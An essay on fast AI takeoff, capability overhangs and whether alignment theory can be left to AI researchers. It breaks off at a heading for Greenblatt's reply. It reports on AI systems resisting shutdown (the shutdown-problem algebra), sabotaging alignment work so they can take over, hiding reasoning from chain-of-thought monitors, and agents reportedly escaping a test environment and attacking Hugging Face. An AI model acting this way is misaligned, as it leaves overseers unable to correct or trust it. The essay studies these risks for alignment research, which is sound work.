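# Fast AI takeoff, capability overhangs and the case for doing alignment theory in advance

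## Crunch time and the argument that rests on it

AI alignment is the field of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Most alignment researchers run experiments, training models and testing how they behave. Alignment theory is the conceptual and mathematical study of what it would take for a very capable AI to pursue the intended goals. It includes agent foundations, the theory of goals, beliefs and decisions in such systems. Some people now argue that this slow work can wait because AI systems will soon be able to do it. They expect a short period, often called crunch time, when AI is good enough to do alignment research and people can still control it.

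### An open question: the off switch

The shutdown problem is an example of alignment theory in practice. Suppose a company wants an AI agent that it can always switch off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley divided this goal into three requirements, which Thorstad (2026) restates in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*: the agent shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, it does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently. Each requirement is easy to meet alone, but it is hard to build one agent that meets all three, for reasons that can be shown with a little algebra.

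Suppose someone will press the shutdown button with probability g if the agent leaves it alone, and the agent can lower this probability to f by interfering. Let U be the value the agent assigns to a future in which it keeps running, and P the value it assigns to one in which it stops. Leaving the button alone is worth gP + (1 − g)U, and interfering is worth fP + (1 − f)U. Interfering is therefore better by (g − f)(U − P), which is positive whenever U is greater than P. An agent can get more of almost any job done while it is running, so it interferes. If P is greater than U, the agent tries to get itself switched off. Thornley proved a version of this that requires only a few conditions on the agent's preferences, without numerical values.

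The obvious fix is to make the agent indifferent to stopping, so that U always equals P, but an agent that can rank any two futures would then be safe and useless. It would be indifferent between stopping and doing its job well, and between stopping and doing its job badly, so it would also have to be indifferent between doing the job well and doing it badly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Thornley's solution, which is an agent with incomplete preferences. Such an agent neither prefers a longer or shorter run nor counts them as equal, so indifference between good and bad work no longer follows.

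Researchers disagree about how far the problem of designing corrigible agents, which accept correction, remains unsolved. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) offers a small set of values meant to meet the full list of requirements, even for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and can copy itself. It also proves that no procedure can decide, for every agent that an attacker has altered, whether it is still safe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still describes designing an agent that is stably indifferent to correction as an unsolved problem, but it cites early work by Nate Soares and colleagues for this, so it is weak evidence against the 2025 proposal. Thorstad objects that arguments for expecting shutdown to fail in a catastrophe need further assumptions about what the agent values, and that the proposed solutions reduce performance considerably.

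Soares and colleagues framed the problem in 2015. Eleven years later, people in the field still argue about what would count as solving it, which is one reason to expect alignment theory to take many years.

Another reason is serial time, meaning research time that extra workers cannot shorten because each step depends on the one before. Ten more mathematicians cannot start on a proof until someone has found the right definition. Soares treats serial time as a critical resource in *A note about differential technological development*. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in turning a vague worry into a precise question and choosing which questions matter.

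There also seems to be a lot of work left. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants mathematical explanations of why a neural network behaves as it does. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of test networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts; the largest language models have trillions. According to a summary of *AlgZoo* (2026), ARC failed to fully understand one network of 432 parameters. In August 2026 ARC's director, Paul Christiano, wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that its methods could not yet explain even the simplest networks. For alignment as a whole, *How hard a problem is alignment* puts the work at 10 to 20 percent done, but this is one person's guess, and nobody has a reliable way to measure progress on a problem of unknown size.

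### The timeline

Arrival is the point at which AI systems can first do most alignment research as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI that works things out much better and faster than humans in nearly every field. Takeoff is the rise from roughly human level to superintelligence. Crunch time, also called the window, runs from arrival until people can no longer control or correct AI.

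```
today --------- arrival ---------- loss of control ---------- superintelligence
                   |------- window -------|
                   |-------------------- takeoff ---------------------|
```

The spacing is a guess, and the order is partly a guess too. An AI might become very good at improving AI while remaining poor at alignment research. AI that is useful for alignment research would then arrive late, and the window would be shorter or nonexistent.

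A takeoff is fast if it takes weeks or months, though usage varies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" for minutes to days and "moderate" for months or years, while the wiki entry *AI Takeoff* describes a "soft" takeoff as one lasting years or decades. Writers also disagree about when takeoff begins. Bostrom measured it from human-level AI, but in Christiano's picture of a gradual takeoff, the acceleration is under way before then.

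### Where "crunch time" comes from

The phrase "crunch time" is older than the argument. Bostrom used it as the title of the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about the dangers of machines smarter than people. According to the reading-group notes *Superintelligence 29*, he sorts intellectual questions in that chapter by whether an early answer matters. Much of mathematics and philosophy can wait, since people or machines will probably be better equipped for it later, but AI safety can't. In this sense, crunch time had already begun. The notes also quote the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who disagreed and compared work on evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars.

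In 2021 a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, asked how alignment researchers should prepare for "final crunch time", meaning the last few months or years before the deadline. It distinguished this from crunch time in general, which was the whole century. The post started from a claim then in circulation, that most alignment research would happen right at the end. It advised researchers to learn the relevant fields beforehand, practise adopting new tools quickly, and find out how much rest makes them most productive. It assumed that humans would still be doing the research, with better tools every month. But it also gave a reason why theory might become less central. Alignment research in 2021 was abstract partly because no powerful systems existed to experiment on, and in the final stretch they would exist.

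*Slowing AI*, a later series of posts, used "crunch time" for the period shortly before companies deploy the critical models. It concluded that an extra month then is roughly worth more than one now, though how much more is unclear. Stronger models would help with safety research, researchers would know better what the dangerous systems look like, and governments might be paying attention. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* reports a less cautious view, that most of the relevant safety work will happen at crunch time and that present work is marginal. The post suggests that people who say this are short of ideas, but grants that their reasoning has some logic.

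Ajeya Cotra, who studies the pace of AI progress, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all give AI a growing role in their stated plans for making later AI safe. In the interview, "crunch time" means the period between the automation of AI research and uncontrollable superintelligence. Cotra thinks this period could be short. The Cognitive Revolution re-released the interview in April 2026 as *It's Crunch Time*. In 2014 Bostrom counted AI safety among the questions that could not wait for smarter successors, but in the newer argument, the theoretical part of that work can wait.

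### Overhangs

How long the window lasts depends on how suddenly AI can improve after it arrives. An overhang, which is a stock of something useful to AI that has built up without being used, could cause a sudden improvement.

In a hardware overhang, enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when developers finish the software. For example, a company that trains the first AI able to do research might own enough chips to run a great many copies of it the same week. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* contrasts this with a case where the software comes first, each system is very expensive to run, and powerful AI stays rare for a while.

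An algorithmic overhang exists when much better learning methods are possible on present hardware but nobody has found them. A similar gap existed in ordinary computing. In 2010 a council of advisers to the US president reported that a standard production-planning problem had become 43 million times faster to solve between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. With the algorithms of 2003, the computers of 1988 could in principle have solved the problem tens of thousands of times faster than they did.

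The third kind is an elicitation overhang, in which existing models have abilities that small changes in prompting or tools, or a little further training, would bring out. For example, a model that gets a long calculation wrong when it answers at once may get it right when prompted to write out the steps.

An overhang is a stock that shrinks as it is used. A software intelligence explosion would be a continuing process in which progress accelerates because AI improves AI algorithms and data, without more chips. The two can combine, because such a process would draw on an algorithmic overhang.

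Writers use "overhang" inconsistently, which can make the original debates hard to follow. *Taboo “compute overhang”* found no agreed meaning for "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang". When its author asked friends, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author considered this definition useless because very little hardware would be enough with good enough methods, so the statement is meaningless unless the methods are specified. The post instead proposes that an overhang exists to the extent that developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. A commenter suggested splitting the term into the slack available before human-level AI and the slack that such an AI could exploit afterwards. A reader of *We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* pointed out that another writer had used "hardware overhang" for what that post calls an algorithmic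 overhang. Both labels can describe a situation in which the chips are good enough but the algorithms are not.

Since January 2026 companies have also given "capability overhang" a commercial meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, applied the term to countries that lag in using AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, heard the idea repeatedly at that month's World Economic Forum in Davos. This commercial overhang differs from an elicitation overhang because the abilities are already on sale and customers aren't using them. If every customer caught up, the economy might change a good deal, but the best model would be no more capable.

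### The argument

With these terms in place, the case for letting alignment theory wait is short.

1. Powerful AI is near. Arrival is probably only a few years away.
2. Alignment theory is slow. Human researchers will not finish it before arrival.
3. AI will do the theory in the window, while people can still control it.
4. So humans should do other work now.

"Other work" usually means research with a quicker return: testing present models, studying their internals, monitoring models that nobody fully trusts, or working on policy. The conclusion depends on opportunity cost. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 post against the argument, wrote that if only months or a few years remain, every hour spent on deep theory is taken from safety work on existing systems. The commenter guessed, without giving a calculation, that short timelines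 make long-horizon research about ten times less useful.

If AI is near and theory is slow, the systems will arrive before the theory is ready, which would by itself be grounds for alarm. The case for waiting rests on the premise that AI will do the theory in the window, which assumes the window is long enough. Suppose the remaining theory needs T years of serial work at human speed, AI does that work s times faster, and people need a further period V to check the results and build them into real systems. The plan succeeds only if T/s + V fits inside the window. If T is 20 years, for illustration, and V is ignored, a one-year window requires a 20-fold speed-up of serial work, a one-month window requires 240-fold, and a two-week window requires about 520-fold. Faster AI does not by itself shorten V. Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that people may struggle to make sense of AI solutions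 in uncharted areas fast enough to trust and use them.

Cotra, who is fairly optimistic about using AI for safety work, told 80,000 Hours that the plan needs the window to be long enough for people to notice they are in it, and to last at least six months or a year even if nobody slows development. Cotra said the plan does not work if AI goes from some threshold of generality to superintelligence within days or weeks.

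The argument for waiting depends on how quickly capability can rise after advanced AI arrives, and on how much theory researchers can do in the time left. If the rise takes only weeks or months, that will be too little time for the theory. This could be a reason to start now, or a reason to give up on the theory if human researchers wouldn't finish in time even if they started now.

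## The case for leaving alignment theory to AI researchers

People who would leave alignment theory to AI usually agree that the theory matters, but think it can wait. They expect researchers in the window when AI can do this work to have far more labour and far better evidence than anyone has now, so theory done today would add little to theirs. They expect such a window because companies exploit a profitable ability as soon as it barely works, so capability should increase in visible steps.

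### More labour, and real systems to study

Once AI researchers exist, a company could run as many as its chips allow. In the interview that The Cognitive Revolution re-released, Cotra illustrates this with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable people inside one company. AI researchers would also be cheap to run. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, put the cost of one at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people.

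Their experiment is direct evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. They chose ten common failures, such as deception and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents built on the model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. A method had to improve scores on several tests without harming general ability. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a further test that the team had hidden from the agents.

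Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also had up to eight hours each to devise methods, together covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. The comparison favours the agents, since the people could not see their results and revise, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Anthropic, whose fellows programme hosted the work, adds that nobody tested whether the improvements persist after extensive further training. The agents also had a score to optimise, which theorists usually lack.

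Waiting also lets researchers work with the actual systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment has generally been closely tied to progress in AI itself. For example, researchers could not have developed chain-of-thought monitoring (reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts) until models reasoned in words.

Pachocki applies this to theory as well. There is no satisfactory theory of how a model's behaviour generalizes, meaning how it carries over to situations unlike its training, and Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to develop one soon without the help of more powerful AI. This judgement is nearly the whole case for waiting, but Pachocki gives no argument for it, and Pachocki's company is building the more powerful AI.

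### The cost of starting early

Some safety researchers reason that it might be better to postpone a project, because if AI tools keep improving, work that would take a year now may take a few weeks later. A well-known puzzle about interstellar travel follows the same reasoning. A later ship with a better engine may overtake an earlier one, so the first crew might have done better to stay at home and work on engines.

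Unlike a ship, a research team can adopt better tools halfway through, so starting early never makes a project finish later. But waiting saves labour. Suppose tools steadily double the speed of research every year, and a project needs ten years of work at today's speed. A team that starts now finishes in about three years. A team that waits two years finishes only five and a half months later, with less than a year and a half of work, and has had two years free for something else.

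That advantage depends on the deadline. If people lose control of AI after two years, the first team has done a little over 40 percent of the work and the second has done none.

The argument is strongest for research where most of the effort goes into writing code and running experiments. A theorist looking for the right definition gains little from an AI that only programs well, though an AI that is good at mathematics could help a great deal. Cotra thought it plausible that AI would become very good at mathematical research, and suggested that funders might then favour mathematical safety work because it would be easy to expand. Pachocki writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics by focusing on it more, but puts automated AI research and alignment research first.

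### Why the window should exist

None of this helps if AI goes from modest to overwhelming before anyone can use it for alignment research. Christiano made the best-known argument that it won't in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post revisited older arguments by Robin Hanson and added new ones.

Much of the case is about money. Before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone can build a slightly worse one. Suppose a company could raise a huge sum to train an AI able to take over the world. Six months earlier, another company could have raised half as much for an AI that transformed the economy, and made enormous profits in the meantime. Investors have no reason to pass that up, so someone builds and sells the weaker system first. Christiano accepts that progress can jump in neglected fields. Computer Go, for example,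 improved suddenly when a large company took it up, because few people had invested in it before. But AI research as a whole now attracts so much money that cheap improvements are found quickly.

Under Christiano's proposed test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the usual growth rate of about 3 percent, a doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be a shock.

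In a 2021 exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden takeoff, Christiano described how the acceleration might go. At some point AI doubles the pace of the whole field of AI research. Another doubling might take six months, and the next one three. Christiano gave only those first terms, but if each doubling kept taking half as long as the one before, the series 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … would add up to 12 months. The first four doublings in the series would take more than 11 months, and all the others would fall in the last three weeks. A smooth takeoff can therefore end very abruptly, but people would still have most of a year with AI that is useful and not yet overwhelming.

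The standard counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones, yet chimpanzees have almost no technology, so a small change in design seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting for technology, and abilities that aren't selected for can change suddenly as a side effect, whereas AI companies select directly for usefulness. Yudkowsky replies that the example still shows that such leaps are possible, and that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. For example, if each neutron in a nuclear reactor produces 0.999 new ones on average, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 it grows exponentially. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replies that a new kind of algorithm could skip the mediocre stage.

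Progress up to 2026 looks more like Christiano's picture. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in June, AI agents in the company's research organization first put in more working time than its people, and that agents still needed human help on more than half of the longer tasks they completed. This doesn't settle the dispute, because Yudkowsky also expected weaker systems to come first. He disagreed with Christiano about how much warning they would give.

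*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* draws a stronger conclusion from gradualism, arguing that it might be safest for powerful AI to come soon, provided that takeoff is slow and continuous. Christiano was more guarded. He thought a slow takeoff would last only a few years, and that people who hadn't prepared could easily mishandle it. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people held back from using AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. So the gradualist argument supports the claim that there will be a window, but it doesn't justify failing to prepare for it.

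### What the companies plan

In 2023 Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, then at OpenAI, announced a plan to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and scale up its work with vast amounts of computing power. Cotra claims that the leading AI companies now have some version of this plan, and the 2026 documents from OpenAI and, less directly, from Anthropic support that claim.

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and points out that such a system could also do alignment research. Pachocki lists building this researcher as the first of OpenAI's three priorities, followed by working through the alignment problem with it and finding ways to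 keep people involved as AI improves itself.

Anthropic has been more tentative about alignment research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) asks whether models that help to build their successors could give alignment researchers the same boost. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated in October 2026, the company calls it plausible that as soon as early 2027 AI could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields including AI itself. By then it expects to have better security, monitoring of its own AI development and regular alignment audits in place, among other measures. In the same update, it retired its main alignment goal, much of which it had met, while it reconsiders which goals are most effective.

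OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors, and that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, finds Pachocki's essay circular because its best reason for building more powerful AI quickly is the need to defend against powerful AI. The alignment plan is less circular if, as Cotra describes it, each generation of AI only has to help align the next. The first generation must then be trustworthy enough to begin this work, and each later one must finish its alignment work before its successor arrives.

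### Four ways the plan could fail

Cotra guesses that, by default, about 12 months will separate automated AI research from uncontrollable superintelligence. Elsewhere in the interview she allows for two years or even six, and she gives no calculation. At the time of the interview, 20 October 2025, she expected AI to outdo the best human experts at every remote computer task by the early 2030s. By March 2026 she had written that she had underestimated AI again. Her revision implies that the period between automated research and superintelligence will start sooner, but it is weak evidence about how long that period will last.

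The written summary of the interview in *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan* (80,000 Hours, 2026) lists four ways the plan could fail.

**The companies don't redirect the labour to safety.** Cotra thinks this is the most likely failure, because competitors will be close behind. Of 100,000 AI workers, perhaps 100 would end up on safety. She complained that no company had committed to spending a particular share of its AI labour on safety. OpenAI's September documents and Anthropic's October roadmap still contained no such commitment.

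In the summer of 2026, after its agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power in its remaining experiments with its most advanced class of models went to testing safety and security improvements. In August it restricted those models again because of their hacking abilities. Computing for them fell by 59 percent the following week, and other models used about 85 percent of the computing power this freed. This suggests that a company can redirect resources within days after a bad scare, but that resources freed by a safety rule tend to return to ordinary development.

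A fast takeoff makes this failure more likely, because a company has to notice what is happening, argue about it and reorganize, and large companies are bad at sudden changes. Cotra would like them to raise the share of AI labour that goes to safety gradually beforehand, so that the final shift is small. For theory, though, the number of workers may matter less than she suggests. If the work has to be done in sequence, 100,000 researchers may not finish much sooner than 100, as long as some of the 100 are working on theory.

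Theorists outside the companies might also struggle to get access to AI. A company with a big lead might keep its best models to itself, or computing power might become too expensive for anyone else. Cotra suggests that funders buy chips, or shares in companies such as Nvidia, so that their wealth rises with the price of computing power.

**AI could be good at AI research but poor at safety research.** Cotra imagines systems that are brilliant at making the next model learn more efficiently but useless for nearly everything else. People would know for six months or a year that superintelligence was coming, but no AI could help them with safety.

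Current training methods improve AI fastest at tasks where success shows up quickly and is hard to fake, such as writing a program that runs. Pachocki confirms that present algorithms generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. Capability research has many clear measures, such as test scores and training costs, so automation should speed it up more than research whose results people struggle to judge.

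The difference between the speedups of theory and capability research matters more than the overall speed. Suppose getting from arrival to loss of control would take C years at the human pace, and AI speeds up that work c times, leaving a window of C/c years. If theory would take T years at the human pace and AI speeds it up s times, it fits in the window only if T/s is less than C/c, not counting the time needed to check the results. Speeding up both kinds of work equally doesn't change whether the theory fits. Cotra suggests that ten years or more of ordinary progress might be squeezed into a year or two. If C is 10 and T is 20, theory has to speed up more than twice as much as capability research, but the argument about measurement implies that it will speed up less.

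Not all safety research is at a disadvantage here. Cotra points out that much of it looks like ordinary machine learning, and Chen and colleagues succeeded because they picked failures with good tests. They contrast these with alignment tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting a model's knowledge. Alignment theory consists mostly of tasks that are hard to supervise. A computer can check a finished proof, but judging whether the theorem captures what people wanted is much harder.

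Cotra proposes using AI systems that are good at AI research to develop the skills that AI is missing. That takes time, and a fast takeoff might not leave any. These narrow systems might even cause a fast takeoff by stumbling on a new architecture or training method that increases AI capabilities very quickly.

**There isn't enough time.** Cotra doesn't think 12 months is enough even if everything else goes well, and would rather spread the transition over ten or twenty years. The shortage of time would be most extreme in a fast takeoff.

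**The AI sabotages the work.** An AI with goals of its own would have reason to do bad alignment research. Cotra adds that it would have the same reason to do bad work on defences against biological weapons, or on helping people to reason better, since good work in any of these areas would make it harder for the AI to take over. People can check everything the AI produces, which slows them down, or they can stop checking and give it the chance to take over. Cotra is fairly optimistic that people can use monitoring and other controls to get useful work out of early systems that are not far beyond human ability.

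OpenAI's main tool for this is chain-of-thought monitoring, and Pachocki reports that the company can rely on it less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down. A fast takeoff gives people less time to catch sabotage, though the speed of progress has no obvious bearing on whether an AI is inclined to sabotage anything. The systems being checked may also soon be far more capable than those checking them. Cotra says that if the controls fail, people will have to do the research without AI, even if they manage to slow AI development. They would then have to rely mostly on the theory they had worked out beforehand.

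### What has to be ready beforehand

Cotra recommends doing now whatever AI will be comparatively worst at during crunch time, especially things with long lead times. Her examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, the capacity to make vaccines and systems for detecting new pathogens. Ideas also need time to become familiar. In an emergency, leaders would think of a treaty between the US and China to slow AI down only if they had known about the idea for years. Governments should also start using AI early, because otherwise regulators will be too slow to keep up with the companies they regulate.

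The list doesn't include alignment theory, but another of Cotra's comments in the interview suggests that parts of it belong there. Asked about bottlenecks, she described deep theory as serial work, with perhaps three or four leaps that even a hundred AIs would have to make one after another. AIs might make each leap much faster than people do, but if a problem needs four, they would have three months for each in a one-year window and only a week for each in a four-week window.

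## The case for theory first: a jump caused by a new algorithm

Christiano's argument for a gradual takeoff assumes that every very capable AI has a slightly worse predecessor that somebody can sell. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who studies the brain for clues about future AI, thinks this assumption will fail in the case that matters most. He expects someone to discover a learning method far better than the one behind present language models, and expects AI built on it to go from obscurity to superintelligence within two years. On this view, an algorithmic overhang already exists, and the discovery would release it. Byrnes described this scenario in June 2025 in *Foom & Doom 1* ("foom" is old slang in the field for a very sudden takeoff). He guessed that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance disagreed with him, because they expect language models to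 improve smoothly until they reach superintelligence.

### From the cortex to superintelligence

The scenario starts from the cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Byrnes regards it as one learning method repeated about 100 million times, in units that each have roughly six layers of cells. The instructions for building it fit into the human genome, which is small, and not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees. Yet this one design, without modification, let people invent farming, computers and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of contradictory theories about what the layers do. A programmer could turn a correct and complete theory into a simulation that did what a cortex does, but no existing simulation comes close. So there is a learning method that can invent sciences and run companies, and nobody knows how it works.

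The method's existence is hard to dispute, but it may not be very different from existing methods. One commenter, who had modelled other parts of the brain, thought that the cortex does much the same kind of thing as a language model, and that other parts of the brain have what AI lacks. If so, the next advance would be an addition to language models, and companies could sell it like any other improvement. Another commenter pointed out that several rival designs have matched the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, but haven't clearly beaten it. This might mean that known methods are near the limit of what any method can do, or only that all these designs share a weakness.

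Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI of the new kind from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation companies used for language models in 2022. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²². He expects researchers to use about ten of Nvidia's H100 chips. At their full rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, these would finish in 23 days, which roughly fits his guess that training to adult level would take a couple of weeks. His estimate of the computation needed rests on his opinions about what the brain computes, and *Foom & Doom 1* doesn't defend it. A commenter put the computation in a human lifetime 15 times higher, at about 3 × 10²³ operations, and priced it at about $200,000, which many universities and small companies could afford.

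Byrnes thinks it will take between 0 and 30 person-years of work to get from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence. Thirty person-years is two years' work for 15 people. According to Byrnes, *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast of a takeoff driven by language models, puts the figure at millions of person-years.

Byrnes expects so little work because the systems learn differently. Language models learn mostly by imitating human text, which makes them useful early, but he thinks it also limits them to roughly the level of existing human knowledge. The new method would have no such head start. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. Getting a program like that to the level of a skilled human takes a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level takes very little more. Few people will care about a new method until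 it does something that language models can't, and by then, Byrnes thinks, its developers will already have overcome every obstacle he can imagine. They can then make the AI bigger and faster, and run a million copies that share what they learn. If they get stuck, they can consult some 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, which will be much easier to use once somebody understands the outline.

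The estimated time between "seemingly irrelevant" and superintelligence is therefore zero to two years. At the low end, a single training run passes both points, perhaps within the same week. The resulting system could work out almost anything much faster than people can, though it would not know everything.

This also lets Byrnes answer the argument about money. A slightly worse version exists beforehand, but few customers want it because language models are better. Its developers don't need the income because their computing costs so little, and their engineers have more to gain by improving it than by preparing it for sale. Superintelligence could then appear in an economy much like the present one.

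Two years is longer than a fast takeoff of weeks or months, but Byrnes counts from when the method still looks irrelevant, well before the window opens. He doesn't expect the new kind of AI to be useful for any intellectual work until near the end of that period. So the window might last almost no time, even if the whole process took two years.

### Why he needs no self-improving loop

Most scenarios this sudden depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes explains why his doesn't with a relation from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*:

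rate of change of intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. Forecasts like *AI 2027* assume that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that AIs doing research add effort even faster. Suppose closing the gap to superintelligence takes a million person-years of work. A thousand human researchers would need a thousand years, so a takeoff within one year is possible only if AI does the work of about a million people. Byrnes gets a similar speed by assuming that recalcitrance is low. If closing the gap takes 30 person-years, 15 people can do it in two years without help from AI.

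Byrnes expects AI to become good at AI research along the way, but thinks this would only cut a little off the end of an already short period. Here he disagrees with Yudkowsky as well as Christiano. Yudkowsky put great weight on AI's skill at improving AI. Byrnes thinks an AI that good at research would owe its skill to a general competence that carries over to every other field, so the decisive part of the jump would already have happened. His scenario therefore doesn't depend on a software intelligence explosion, and the jump could happen even if AI couldn't speed up its own progress for long.

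### Why the theory has to come first

Byrnes has two reasons for doubting that the new kind of AI will solve alignment for its makers. The first, which applies to any AI, is that an unaligned AI doesn't care about solving the problem properly. At best it will try to impress the people who judge its work, and people are often impressed by alignment ideas that are wrong.

The other reason is that, in this scenario, by the time the new AI can contribute to alignment research, it will also be able to invent superintelligence, which will be easier. Inventing superintelligence will take a little more iteration on something that nearly works, while alignment research will still require new concepts and the ability to foresee problems that have never come up.

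In the last section's example, 20 years of theory and 10 years of capability research remained, so AI had to speed up theory more than twice as much as capability research. If only a month of capability research remains, the factor rises from 2 to 240. Byrnes concludes that people must do the serious preparation while the new method is obscure and good only for toy demonstrations, or even earlier.

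Theorists can start work before anyone finds the new algorithm if, as Byrnes expects, it resembles the brain's, because brains can be studied now. He is researching how the brain's built-in rewards lead people to care about one another, in the hope that designers can do something similar for AI. In a February 2026 interview, he said he thinks this will be necessary because an AI that chooses actions for their results, whether it learns from rewards or plans ahead, will be ruthless unless someone finds a way to build in kindness. An AI trained to imitate people, he said, picks up roughly human manners. If he is right, the good behaviour of present language models is weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

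This research would lose much of its value if the new method turned out to be nothing like a brain. That risk is smaller for more abstract theory. The shutdown problem, for example, arises from an agent's preferences, so it doesn't matter much which learning method produced the agent.

### Work that must wait and work that need not

Byrnes's *“Endgame safety” for AGI* (2023) had made a more general case for starting early. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. "Endgame safety" is his name for whatever safety work remains to be done in the last moments before people have AI that could get irreversibly out of control, or even after that. He accepts that some of this work can't happen earlier. For example, someone should check what a bug in any given line of the AI's code would do, which is impossible until the code exists.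 But he objects to two conclusions people draw from this.

One view is that the field should hurry towards the endgame so that the important work can begin. Byrnes answers that this is like putting every alignment researcher to sleep for some years, because they would do the endgame work either way but lose the years before it. After a reader complained that hardly anyone holds this view, he added a more careful version, in which an early endgame is more likely to go well because less spare hardware will have accumulated. He thinks this depends too much on guessing which bottleneck will be overcome first. He also believes there is already far more hardware than a fast takeoff would require.

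A commenter offered a different reason to hurry, which is that alignment's share of automated research may shrink as more companies compete. In early 2023 three companies had the best models, and one of them was largely focused on safety, so if automated research had started then, perhaps a third of it would have gone to alignment. With five more competitors two years later, the share might be an eighth. This assumes that companies with early access to AI researchers would use them for alignment, and Cotra thinks the most likely way for the plan to fail is that they won't.

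The other conclusion is essentially the case for waiting, that safety funding should shift from present work to later researchers. Byrnes agrees that they will know more and have prototypes to test, but says they will be much worse off in other ways:

- If they take their time, someone less careful may deploy a system first.
- Clearing up confused concepts may take years however many people work on it, and persuading a whole field can take longer. Evolution and plate tectonics won general acceptance only gradually, partly because some opponents never changed their minds and had to be replaced by a younger generation.
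- Early findings about safety can influence which kind of AI people build. Once one approach is nearly finished, a safer one has little chance of catching up.
- Seeing a fault is different from knowing how to fix it. A prototype might deceive its makers every time they run the same test, and their fix might only teach it to avoid getting caught. Or they might find that the whole approach is wrong, with no time left to start again.

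These points mostly assume human researchers. AI researchers would remove the problem of hiring and might clarify concepts much faster, but they would help less with the other problems. A company weeks from finishing a system may refuse to scrap it even if an AI finds the flaw, and people who need years to accept an idea may still need years when an AI explains it.

### Objections and replies

The most natural objection to the scenario is that someone would already have found a much better method if one existed. Byrnes grants that technologies with huge profit potential rarely make sudden leaps that could have come years earlier, but he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis to make the point that a solution can be short and elegant and still take a very long time to find. The hypothesis,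 a famous mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize, was still open when he wrote, and AI helped to prove it in November 2026.

Suitcases are a weak comparison, because few people were trying to improve them, whereas AI attracts enormous investment. A better answer is that most of this money goes into language models. In the 2026 interview, Byrnes called reinforcement learning, the branch he cares about most, a forgotten backwater. But researchers have spent decades and billions of dollars trying and failing to understand the cortex, so the method may be very hard to find. Byrnes guesses that finding it will take another 5 to 25 years.

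Others object that language models will reach superintelligence before any rival approach takes off. Byrnes doesn't believe language models will ever reach it, whatever extra training or tools people give them. He says in *Foom & Doom 1* that he won't argue for this view, that he could be wrong, and that he is glad other people are planning for that case.

A third group accepts that there will be a new method but expects language models to discover it, as one more step in a continuous process of AI doing AI research. Byrnes replies that language models will help only as search engines and programming libraries do. He adds that he isn't sure he would care if he were wrong, because he considers the world before the discovery a lesser problem that most alignment researchers are already working on.

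It matters a lot for alignment theory, though, because if language models can invent a new way of learning, they may also be able to do theory, and they might do the theory first.

### Greenblatt's reply

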